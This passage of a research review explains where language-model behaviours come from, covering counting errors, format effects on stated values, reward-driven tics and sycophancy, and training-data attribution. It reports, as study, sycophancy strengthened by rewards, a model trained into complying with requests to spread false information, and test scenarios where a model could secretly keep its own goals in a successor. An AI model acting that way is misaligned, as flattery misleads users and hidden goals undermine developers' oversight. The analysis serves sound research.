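This is an argument about what is possible, and Boman reports no experiments. A real model may never have learned which letters a rare token contains, in which case tokenization would contribute to the error. Boman also summarizes a 2024 study by Fu and colleagues, in which the frequency of words and tokens had little effect on letter counting. Errors were more closely associated with a word's length, its number of tokens and its repeated letters. Longer words usually have more tokens and more repeated letters, so we can't tell from these associations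 which of the three causes the errors.

Boman proposes separate tests. If the way a word is split into tokens matters, accuracy should change when a model receives the same word as different tokens. If counting is the difficulty, accuracy should fall with more repeated letters even when the number of tokens stays the same. Accuracy should improve when the model writes out the letters before answering, and drop when a mistake is inserted into those letters.

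### Counting the items in a list

Models can miscount items even when the items aren't hidden inside tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to answer with a single number how many items each list contained. Some lists used common English words and others used random strings of consonants and digits, which had about four times as many tokens per item.

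If extra tokens made counting harder, accuracy should have been lower for the random strings. It was higher in every model:

| Model | Common words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% |

As Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge, random strings are also more distinctive than words like "apple" and "table", which may make them easier to keep apart. This advantage could outweigh some harm from the extra tokens. The result shows that more tokens don't always make counting harder, but tokenization could still affect it.

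The wrong answers also had patterns that a general difficulty with tokens would not predict. Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for lists of 10 common words but only 5% of the time for lists of 11, often answering 12. Llama's mistakes were almost always too low, and OLMo's clustered around a few mid-range numbers. These models have different tokenizers, so tokenization could still explain the differences between them. Comparing one model before and after post-training is more informative because the tokenizer stays the same. In Qwen 2.5 32B, post-training widened the gap between even and odd list lengths from 47 to 77 points.

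Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether the networks contained the correct count by training a simple linear formula to predict it from the internal vector at the position where the answer begins. When a model answered wrongly, the formula still recovered the correct count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% when they shuffled the labels. The information needed for a correct answer had therefore usually reached the end of the network. This does not prove that the network could use that information, since a formula can rely on patterns that the rest of the network does not use.

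Accuracy rose to at least 97% in the three models that Ait Hou and colleagues prompted to list the items before giving the number. The items still had the same tokens, but the models could now build up the count in their own text. This matches Boman's prediction about writing out letters.

These are older open models, and they were tested on list items rather than letters, but the same pattern may extend to letters. Ait Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues, which found that the early and middle layers contained the correct count and later layers suppressed it.

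### Unfamiliar symbols in code

Computer code provides another test. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs and formal rules for running them, then asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, they replaced ordinary operators such as "+" with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in modern text. The rules defined each new symbol, so the answers stayed the same.

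GPT-4o-mini got 24% of the programs right with ordinary symbols and 8.4% with the rare letters. Tokenization was a plausible cause, because each rare letter can take several tokens and the typical program grew from 81 tokens to 142. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with unusual symbols that each took a single token, and accuracy was 7.0%. A second set of formal rules gave much the same result (8.2% and 6.2%).

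Removing the extra tokens therefore did not restore the lost accuracy. But this control was run on only one older model, whose scores were already so low that a small effect would be hard to see. A rare symbol with its own token may also have a poorly trained embedding, so the control removes the extra length but not necessarily every tokenization problem.

Thimmaiah and colleagues avoided both difficulties in another condition, which kept the ordinary symbols but swapped their meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. The programs had as many tokens as before, all of them familiar, yet GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 6%. The model apparently kept using the usual meanings despite the rules in the prompt, which is a learned disposition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with the swapped meanings and 100% with the rare letters, so a language model can handle both versions.

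### Letter counting in newer models

None of these studies measures letter counting in the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' tests of recent open models, in which Qwen3.8-27B could repeat, spell and count the characters in 88% of its vocabulary entries with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The model has evidently learned the spelling of most of its tokens, although it never receives their letters directly. Counting all the characters in one token is easier than finding every r in a long word, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the model would get the harder task right.

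Models can fail less often without a new tokenizer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 28% fewer entries than the 8-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 5% fewer than Qwen3.6-27B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The tokenizer therefore didn't make those failures unavoidable, though it may have made the spellings harder to learn. Some problems have persisted across several generations of models, and Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

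Correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model has become better at counting letters, because the example is famous and the model may have seen the answer in training. The model may also write the word out letter by letter first, which gives it new tokens to count. Boman recommends including invented words in tests and recording the exact tokens each model receives. If a new model did better on such words with the old tokenizer and without writing out the letters, the improvement would have to come from what the network had learned or its size and design.

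## Stated opinions and values that change with the question format

When a model picks an option in a political survey, researchers have to work out whether the choice reflects a view or only the layout of the question. They can't check an opinion against a correct answer, as they can with a letter count.

Most studies take their questions from surveys of people. The prompt gives a question and lettered options and ends with "Answer:". Researchers take the probability of each letter as the next token and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. With two options, probabilities of 0.42 for "A" and 0.18 for "B" become 70% and 30%. Other studies let the model write its answer and count the answers over many runs. In personality questionnaires, the model rates statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers average the ratings for each trait.

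### How a letter can pass for an opinion

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One model ignores the question and picks "A" 70% of the time, a second supports the policy, and a third does some of both. The invented figures show how often each model answers "yes":

| | "Yes" is option A | "Yes" is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the letter A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
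| Supports the policy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Does some of both | 85% | 45% | 65% |

With "yes" as option A, the first two models look identical. Reversing the options shows the difference between them, and averaging over both orders removes the effect of the letter. This effect can also skew the results of a whole survey. If the left-wing answer is option A in 80 of 100 questions, the first model will give about 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 62 left-wing answers and seem to lean left. Shuffling the options brings the count back to about 50.

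Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this effect in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They defined A-bias as the probability of choosing "A", averaged over all orders of the options, minus the 1/k expected by chance with k options. The first model in the table has an A-bias of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, about as strong in base models as in post-trained ones. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter "A" to other places in the list, so it was not only a preference for the first position.

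Averaged over the orders, the base models' probabilities were almost equal across the options, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split may be a sensible answer to a census question. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related problem in opinion surveys with thousands of questions. A model that splits 50–50 on every question will match a group that splits 55–45 more closely than one that splits 90–10, even if the model has no views. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported that base models best matched the opinions of people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes. These groups' answers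 were the closest to an even split.

Studies of moral judgment have the same weakness. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

### Questionnaires that give unstable results

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four-point answer scales. They reversed the scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. A study that matches models to national cultures could therefore get a different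 match by reversing the scale.

They also had the models compare job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before a rating significantly changed preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did telling the model to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. These results are weaker evidence of instability than the reversed-scale result, because a model may reach a better judgment by reasoning first, and a manager and an applicant can sensibly want different things from a letter.

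In the PERSIST study, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected over two million responses to personality questionnaires from 25 open models. They presented the questions in 250 random orders, kept the answer options in the same order, and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. The models answered one question at a time with their earlier answers still in the prompt, so reordering the questions also changed the conversation before each one.

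With randomness set to zero, larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for single questions on the five-point scale. A trait score averages about nine questions, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.3/√9 = 0.1 if the shifts in individual answers were independent. They are probably not fully independent, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

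Reasoning made the answers more variable, although it usually makes judges more consistent. This may be because a statement such as "Tends to find fault with others" gives a model little to check. The reasoning tests also included some randomness, so some of the extra variation may come from chance differences in the longer text.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior, and that training on text by many kinds of people leads them to simulate many personalities. Their experiments do not separate these two possible causes.

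### The case for coherent values

Removing order effects does not always leave an even split. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and combined the results. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favors it, with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

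P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for the other option and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1) ≈ 84% of trials.

The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit, and did so more accurately for larger models. If a model chose only by letter, every pair would average 50%, and the utilities could not predict new choices better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

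The rankings also held up across several changes of format. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they remained highly correlated across seven languages. They also remained highly correlated when the researchers added typos, reworded the question, changed the option labels or put long software logs before the question. When the question listed no options, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time.

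Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

These findings are compatible with the near-even answers to the census. A preference for the letter "A", like position bias in judges, matters most when little else separates the options, as when a base model has to state its own sex. It matters much less when the choice is between a kayak and a fall in global poverty. *Utility Engineering* therefore gives good reason to reject the view that models' stated preferences are only noise.

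### Indifference, or a pull toward a letter

Mazeika and colleagues describe order effects as a learned way of expressing indifference. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money. It preferred the car to $1,000, and $10,000 to the car, whichever option came first. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. They conclude that it answered "A" to indicate that it had no strong preference. In support, they show that utilities fit the model's choices better when its answers are averaged over both orders, which turns such cases into 50–50 choices.

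A constant pull toward "A" would have the same effects, and averaging would still improve the fit. At $3,000, the preference between the car and the money is close to zero, so even a small pull determines the answer, as in the log-odds formula for judges. The example shows that GPT-4o is nearly indifferent at $3,000, but not that it uses the letter to express this or that training taught it to. The A-bias in base models suggests that the pull does not depend on chat training.

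### Adding a neutral option

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, where U is the utility of saving N lives there:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Researchers calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility to a model as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life appeared to be worth roughly ten American lives.

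This ratio can be large even when the preference between nationalities is weak, if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. If two countries have the same a, the ratio is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). Suppose the difference in b is 0.46, enough for the model to choose one country in about 68% of trials when the numbers of lives are equal and both variances are 0.5. If a is 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 to 1. If a is 0.2, so that the number of lives matters less, the same difference in b gives a rate of 10 to 1.

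A coherent ranking does not guarantee coherent amounts either. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate the dollar value of a person's preferences. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $20 to them. The models' estimates did not fit any single utility function well. These were judgments about other people's preferences, but exchange rates between lives also depend on amounts.

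Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparison with GPT-4o. The model favored some of the 11 countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when the scale had a fifth point for "no preference", it chose that point in every comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values, and they chose one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases.

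Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the forced choice creates much of the apparent preference. But chat training may also have taught GPT-4o to give a neutral answer whenever someone asks it to rank human lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A neutral answer therefore doesn't prove that the model would treat the countries equally in a task that requires it to act. Together, the two experiments show only that GPT-4o ranks countries when it must choose and declines to rank them when a neutral answer is allowed.

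### A format effect that training produced

An answer that changes with the question format can reflect a learned disposition rather than a structural artifact, as yes-no bias shows. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this bias with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A biased model answers no when asked whether the person should leave the call and help, and also when asked whether they should stay on the call.

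Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. According to Dolan (2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*), their first study gave 13 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models said "no" too often and had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than the people did. Rewritten dilemmas and everyday conflicts from Reddit gave similar results.

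Their last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Since the three models share an architecture, the difference probably comes from training. The content of the fine-tuning also seems to matter, since Centaur was fine-tuned too but did not have the biases.

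This evidence comes from one model family, and a base model's answers might be too erratic to reveal a consistent bias. Even so, it undermines the inference that a bias is structural if it changes with the question's format. The wording of the question triggers the bias, but training can affect how strongly a model responds to that wording, which in the terms of the mountain bet is an interaction between format and training.

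The direction of the bias is less settled. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts and concluded that they favor "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The published counts do not support this. A consistent model that says "yes" to "Do you agree that this is a definition?" would say "no" when asked whether it disagrees, and vice versa, so it would say "yes" 3,394 times across the two wordings. Four of the models said it between 4,076 and 4,414 times, and GPT-4o said it 3,335 times. The models did contradict themselves, but those four did so mainly by saying "yes" to both wordings.

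### What a yes-or-no answer combines

A "yes" combines a word, a position in the list of options and a verdict on what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated their effects in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma sets an action that does more good overall against one that follows a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the first action when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no":

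stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

If these probabilities are 20% and 90%, the stance is 0.1 and the bias is −0.7, which means the model is nearly neutral on the dilemma but strongly biased toward answering "no".

Reversing the printed order then separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first and −0.49 when "no" was printed first. A preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70 in both orders. A preference for the last option contributed −0.21 when that option was "no" and +0.21 when it was "yes".

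Huang separated a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a tendency to affirm by replacing those words with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and balancing the labels' order and meaning. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna had an ordinary yes-no bias of only −0.08, small enough to pass the usual test. With neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. A bias against the word "yes" had presumably hidden this tendency. At higher reasoning settings, the bias toward affirming fell to +0.32 and then +0.22, while the ordinary bias hardly changed.

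Sonnet 4.5's and Luna's answers therefore need different explanations, although both patterns could be called "yes-no bias". The Llama 3.1 comparison shows that training matters, but not which of these tendencies the chat training introduced.

### What a claim about values must survive

Before concluding that a model holds a value, researchers should check that the result stays consistent when they reorder and relabel the options, reverse the question, and paraphrase it. They should vary these together, because two biases can cancel each other out in a single test, as they did in Luna.

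The test should also include questions on which the model is nearly undecided. Huang found that format biases almost disappear when a model has a firm stance, so a small average bias may only mean that the questions were easy for that model. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had little bias, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and its large biases toward "no" and toward the first option offset each other in the average.

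A value should respond sensibly to changes in what is at stake. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares better and worse versions of an outcome with one fixed alternative, much as one might compare different sums of money with a car. As the outcome improves, a model's choice should switch to it once and not switch back.

The value should also appear when the prompt offers no options. Huang asked models to state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate numerical ratings of the two actions. Several of these models had large biases on yes-or-no questions, so a badly distorted answer doesn't show that a model has no stable view.

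Even consistent statements may not predict a model's actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' preferences and their behavior, even though its fitted utilities are highly accurate. A useful test of GPT-4o's ranking of countries would have the model allocate aid in separate conversations, each mentioning one country and the same level of need. No prompt would ask it to rank lives, so neither a forced choice nor a trained refusal to compare nationalities could determine the result.

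## Tracing a behavior to training data and rewards

A value that persists through every change of format probably comes from training, but that conclusion depends on ruling out other causes. Direct evidence would identify the data or reward responsible and show that changing it changes the behavior. Investigators often identify the likely source without testing it this way, because retraining a large model is expensive.

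### The goblin habit

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff then checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

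Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could choose that added a system prompt asking for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

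OpenAI next examined the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same task many times, and a reward scores each answer. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread, partly through reused text. Developers use some of a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded tic can enter the training data and become stronger. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data did contain many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. (Most of the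 frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding agent.

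Most of these steps are correlations:

| Step | Kind of evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of goblins came from Nerdy responses | Correlation | The Nerdy prompt could produce goblins without any special reward |
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | Correlation | The reward may have favored other playful features of the same answers |
| Mentions rose in parallel without the prompt | Correlation | Another part of training could have raised both |
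| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained goblins | Correlation | The data could reflect the habit without adding to it |
| Mentions fell when OpenAI retired Nerdy | Intervention on the prompt | It did not test the reward |
| OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data | Intervention on training | OpenAI gives no goblin rate for a model trained afterwards |

A learned cause is still by far the most likely, since nothing about a tokenizer or a causal mask would favor goblins over other creatures. But it is unclear which part of training was responsible. OpenAI made both training changes together, so even if a later model were free of goblins, that would not show whether the reward or the reused text mattered more.

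### How a reward strengthens a habit

The doubt about other playful features matters less than it seems. Training on a reward strengthens whatever tends to appear in high-scoring answers, even if something else in those answers earned the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for sycophancy. In their idealized model of training, each answer's probability changes according to

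new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and correction keeps its weight of 0.7, so agreement rises to 54%. If correction earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 14%.

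A behavior therefore becomes more common when it correlates with e^(β × reward) across the model's own answers. The size of the change also depends on how often the behavior occurred before. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same extra point would have raised this to 2.7%. A model that already gives the correct answer with high probability is therefore partly protected against a bad reward.

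In preference training, a reward model usually turns people's choices into scores using log-odds, the scale used earlier to separate quality from position in judges. A few lopsided comparisons can then outweigh many close ones. Suppose each of ten pairs compares an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. The agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs but only 1% in the tenth. Its log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, an average of about −0.09. Correcting answers therefore get a slightly higher reward on average, although most voters preferred the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

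Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. When the reward models scored these answers, the endorsing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so this mechanism can make a model either more or less sycophantic.

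They then varied how strongly the reward influenced which answer was selected. For each prompt, they drew N answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, agreement with the user's mistake rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on the others. This is an intervention, since only the strength of selection changed. It supports a causal link from reward to behavior, but doesn't show how much of a finished assistant's sycophancy comes from this source. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference alignment began.

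### Do people prefer agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the source of the tilt in three human preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An LLM judge rated how agreeable each answer was, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and assessed whether the user's claim was valid.

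In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The same gap for different kinds of claim shows where people favored agreement:

| | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
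| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

(The "moral" columns include claims about disputes between people.)

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly found where agreement is appropriate. This fairly summarizes the Community Alignment data, but Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement more for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Those voters judge answers in their own conversations, so the result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater may share the mistake in the prompt. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and neither group tested the conjecture directly.

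Even a preference for agreeing with valid claims could cause problems if a model learned from it that agreement is rewarded in general. Testing this would require training matched models on the different kinds of comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preferences but did not train on them, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

They did run a training experiment on a different source of reward, in which an LLM judge scores answers against a written rubric. They picked 20 well-meaning values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a judge to reward sycophancy. A language model wrote a rubric for each value and another for its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked the model to include anything about agreement.

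They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps, one with each rubric. Models trained to show the values gave inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. The two models in each pair differed only in their rubrics, so the difference in rubrics caused the gap.

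But a neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.9%, so the chosen values added only two percentage points. With 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that a careless rubric can teach sycophancy, but that effect doesn't explain most of the sycophancy in this model.

Context can have a larger effect than these rubrics did. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Like the swap test, this test measures what triggers the tendency but doesn't show where it came from.

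### Finding the examples responsible

Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples that produced a behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied it to OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and a copy of the network from before preference training. Both that copy and the preference-trained one refused to "write a message spreading false information about a competitor". When the prompt added "(no more than 50 words)", the preference-trained copy complied in 95% of trials, while the earlier copy still refused every time.

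A harmless change of format triggers the behavior, as with yes-no bias in Llama 3.1, but the cause appears to be training. The two copies have the same architecture and tokenizer and differ only in preference training.

That training used about 378,000 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Goodfire ranked them in three steps:

1. It took 150 harmful requests on which the two copies behaved differently. For each one, it fed both answers through the earlier copy, averaged the network's internal values over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences gave a direction for "complies instead of refusing".
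2. It made the same calculation for every training pair, subtracting the rejected answer from the accepted one.
3. It ranked the pairs by how closely their direction matched the first one.

Near the top were pairs that rewarded what the model had learned, such as a crude comic scene about a real athlete, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. But a high rank is still only a correlation. To test the link, Goodfire changed the data and repeated the preference training from the earlier copy:

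| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence about the cause. Removing 8% of the pairs eliminated most of the behavior. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by an LLM judge or a standard gradient-based method eliminated less of it, though those two methods did better when fewer pairs were removed. Scores for mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed, but the model became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

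Swapping the labels reduced harmful answers more, but it is weaker evidence that the original pairs caused them. The swap turns 30,000 examples of complying into examples of refusing, and the new examples might have reduced harmful answers even if the original pairs had played no part. Removing four models' answers is also hard to interpret, because it discards harmless pairs along with harmful ones. Different ranking methods selected different sets of four models.

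The remaining 37% of the behavior may come from pairs that the ranking missed, or from the model learning to follow instructions more generally. The dataset also contained pairs in which refusals were accepted and compliance was rejected, but the model learned to comply anyway. Counting the examples for and against the behavior would therefore have predicted it poorly.

Once the direction was known, ranking all the pairs with this method cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the LLM judge. However, it requires the training data and a copy of the model from before the behavior appeared, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

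### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The OLMo 2 behavior appeared at a known stage of training. When the stage is unknown, cross-tuning can help narrow it down. Itzhak and colleagues used this method to study cognitive biases in OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on both models' original instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination, which produced twelve models. OLMo's dataset was Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks.

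The researchers chose OLMo and T5 because their original fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On a test of whether prior beliefs distort a model's judgment of an argument's logic, with scores from −1 to 1, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. If the instruction data had caused the difference, swapping the datasets should have swapped the signs. Instead, most of the models kept the sign associated with their pretrained model.

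To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and tested whether the points grouped more tightly by pretrained model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when points are closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014, so even the groups based on pretrained model were loose. With a more detailed version of the bias scores, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, scoring 0.034 against 0.066 for the pretrained model.

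The three seeds were necessary because some biases were near zero with one seed and large with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did.

However, this design does not separate the effects of pretraining text from those of architecture. OLMo is a decoder-only network with a causal mask, while T5 is an encoder-decoder, which processes the prompt without that mask and generates its answer with a second network. A bias caused by the mask would persist in OLMo regardless of the instruction data, as would a bias caused by its pretraining text.

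Itzhak and colleagues partly closed this gap by repeating the analysis on versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The fine-tuned models again grouped by the pretrained model they came from. Llama 2 and Mistral are both decoder-only networks of about the same size, so the difference between T5's encoder and OLMo's mask cannot explain this result. But they still differ in their tokenizers, details of attention, and pretraining text. The comparison also included only six models, and their developers had not followed a common fine-tuning recipe.

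The result also depends on how different the instruction datasets are. If they were nearly identical, the choice of pretrained model would look decisive for any pair of models. The safest conclusion is that, for these datasets, the biases mostly come from something before fine-tuning. Attributing them to the pretraining text itself would require comparing models that have the same architecture but were trained on different text.

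### What models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in this synthetic text behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

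The test asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from the first set of questions below but not from the second:

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered | Bad choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
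| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. The evidence that bad examples teach bad behavior is weaker. Those examples added six points in the first set and none in the second, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the six points might be due to chance.

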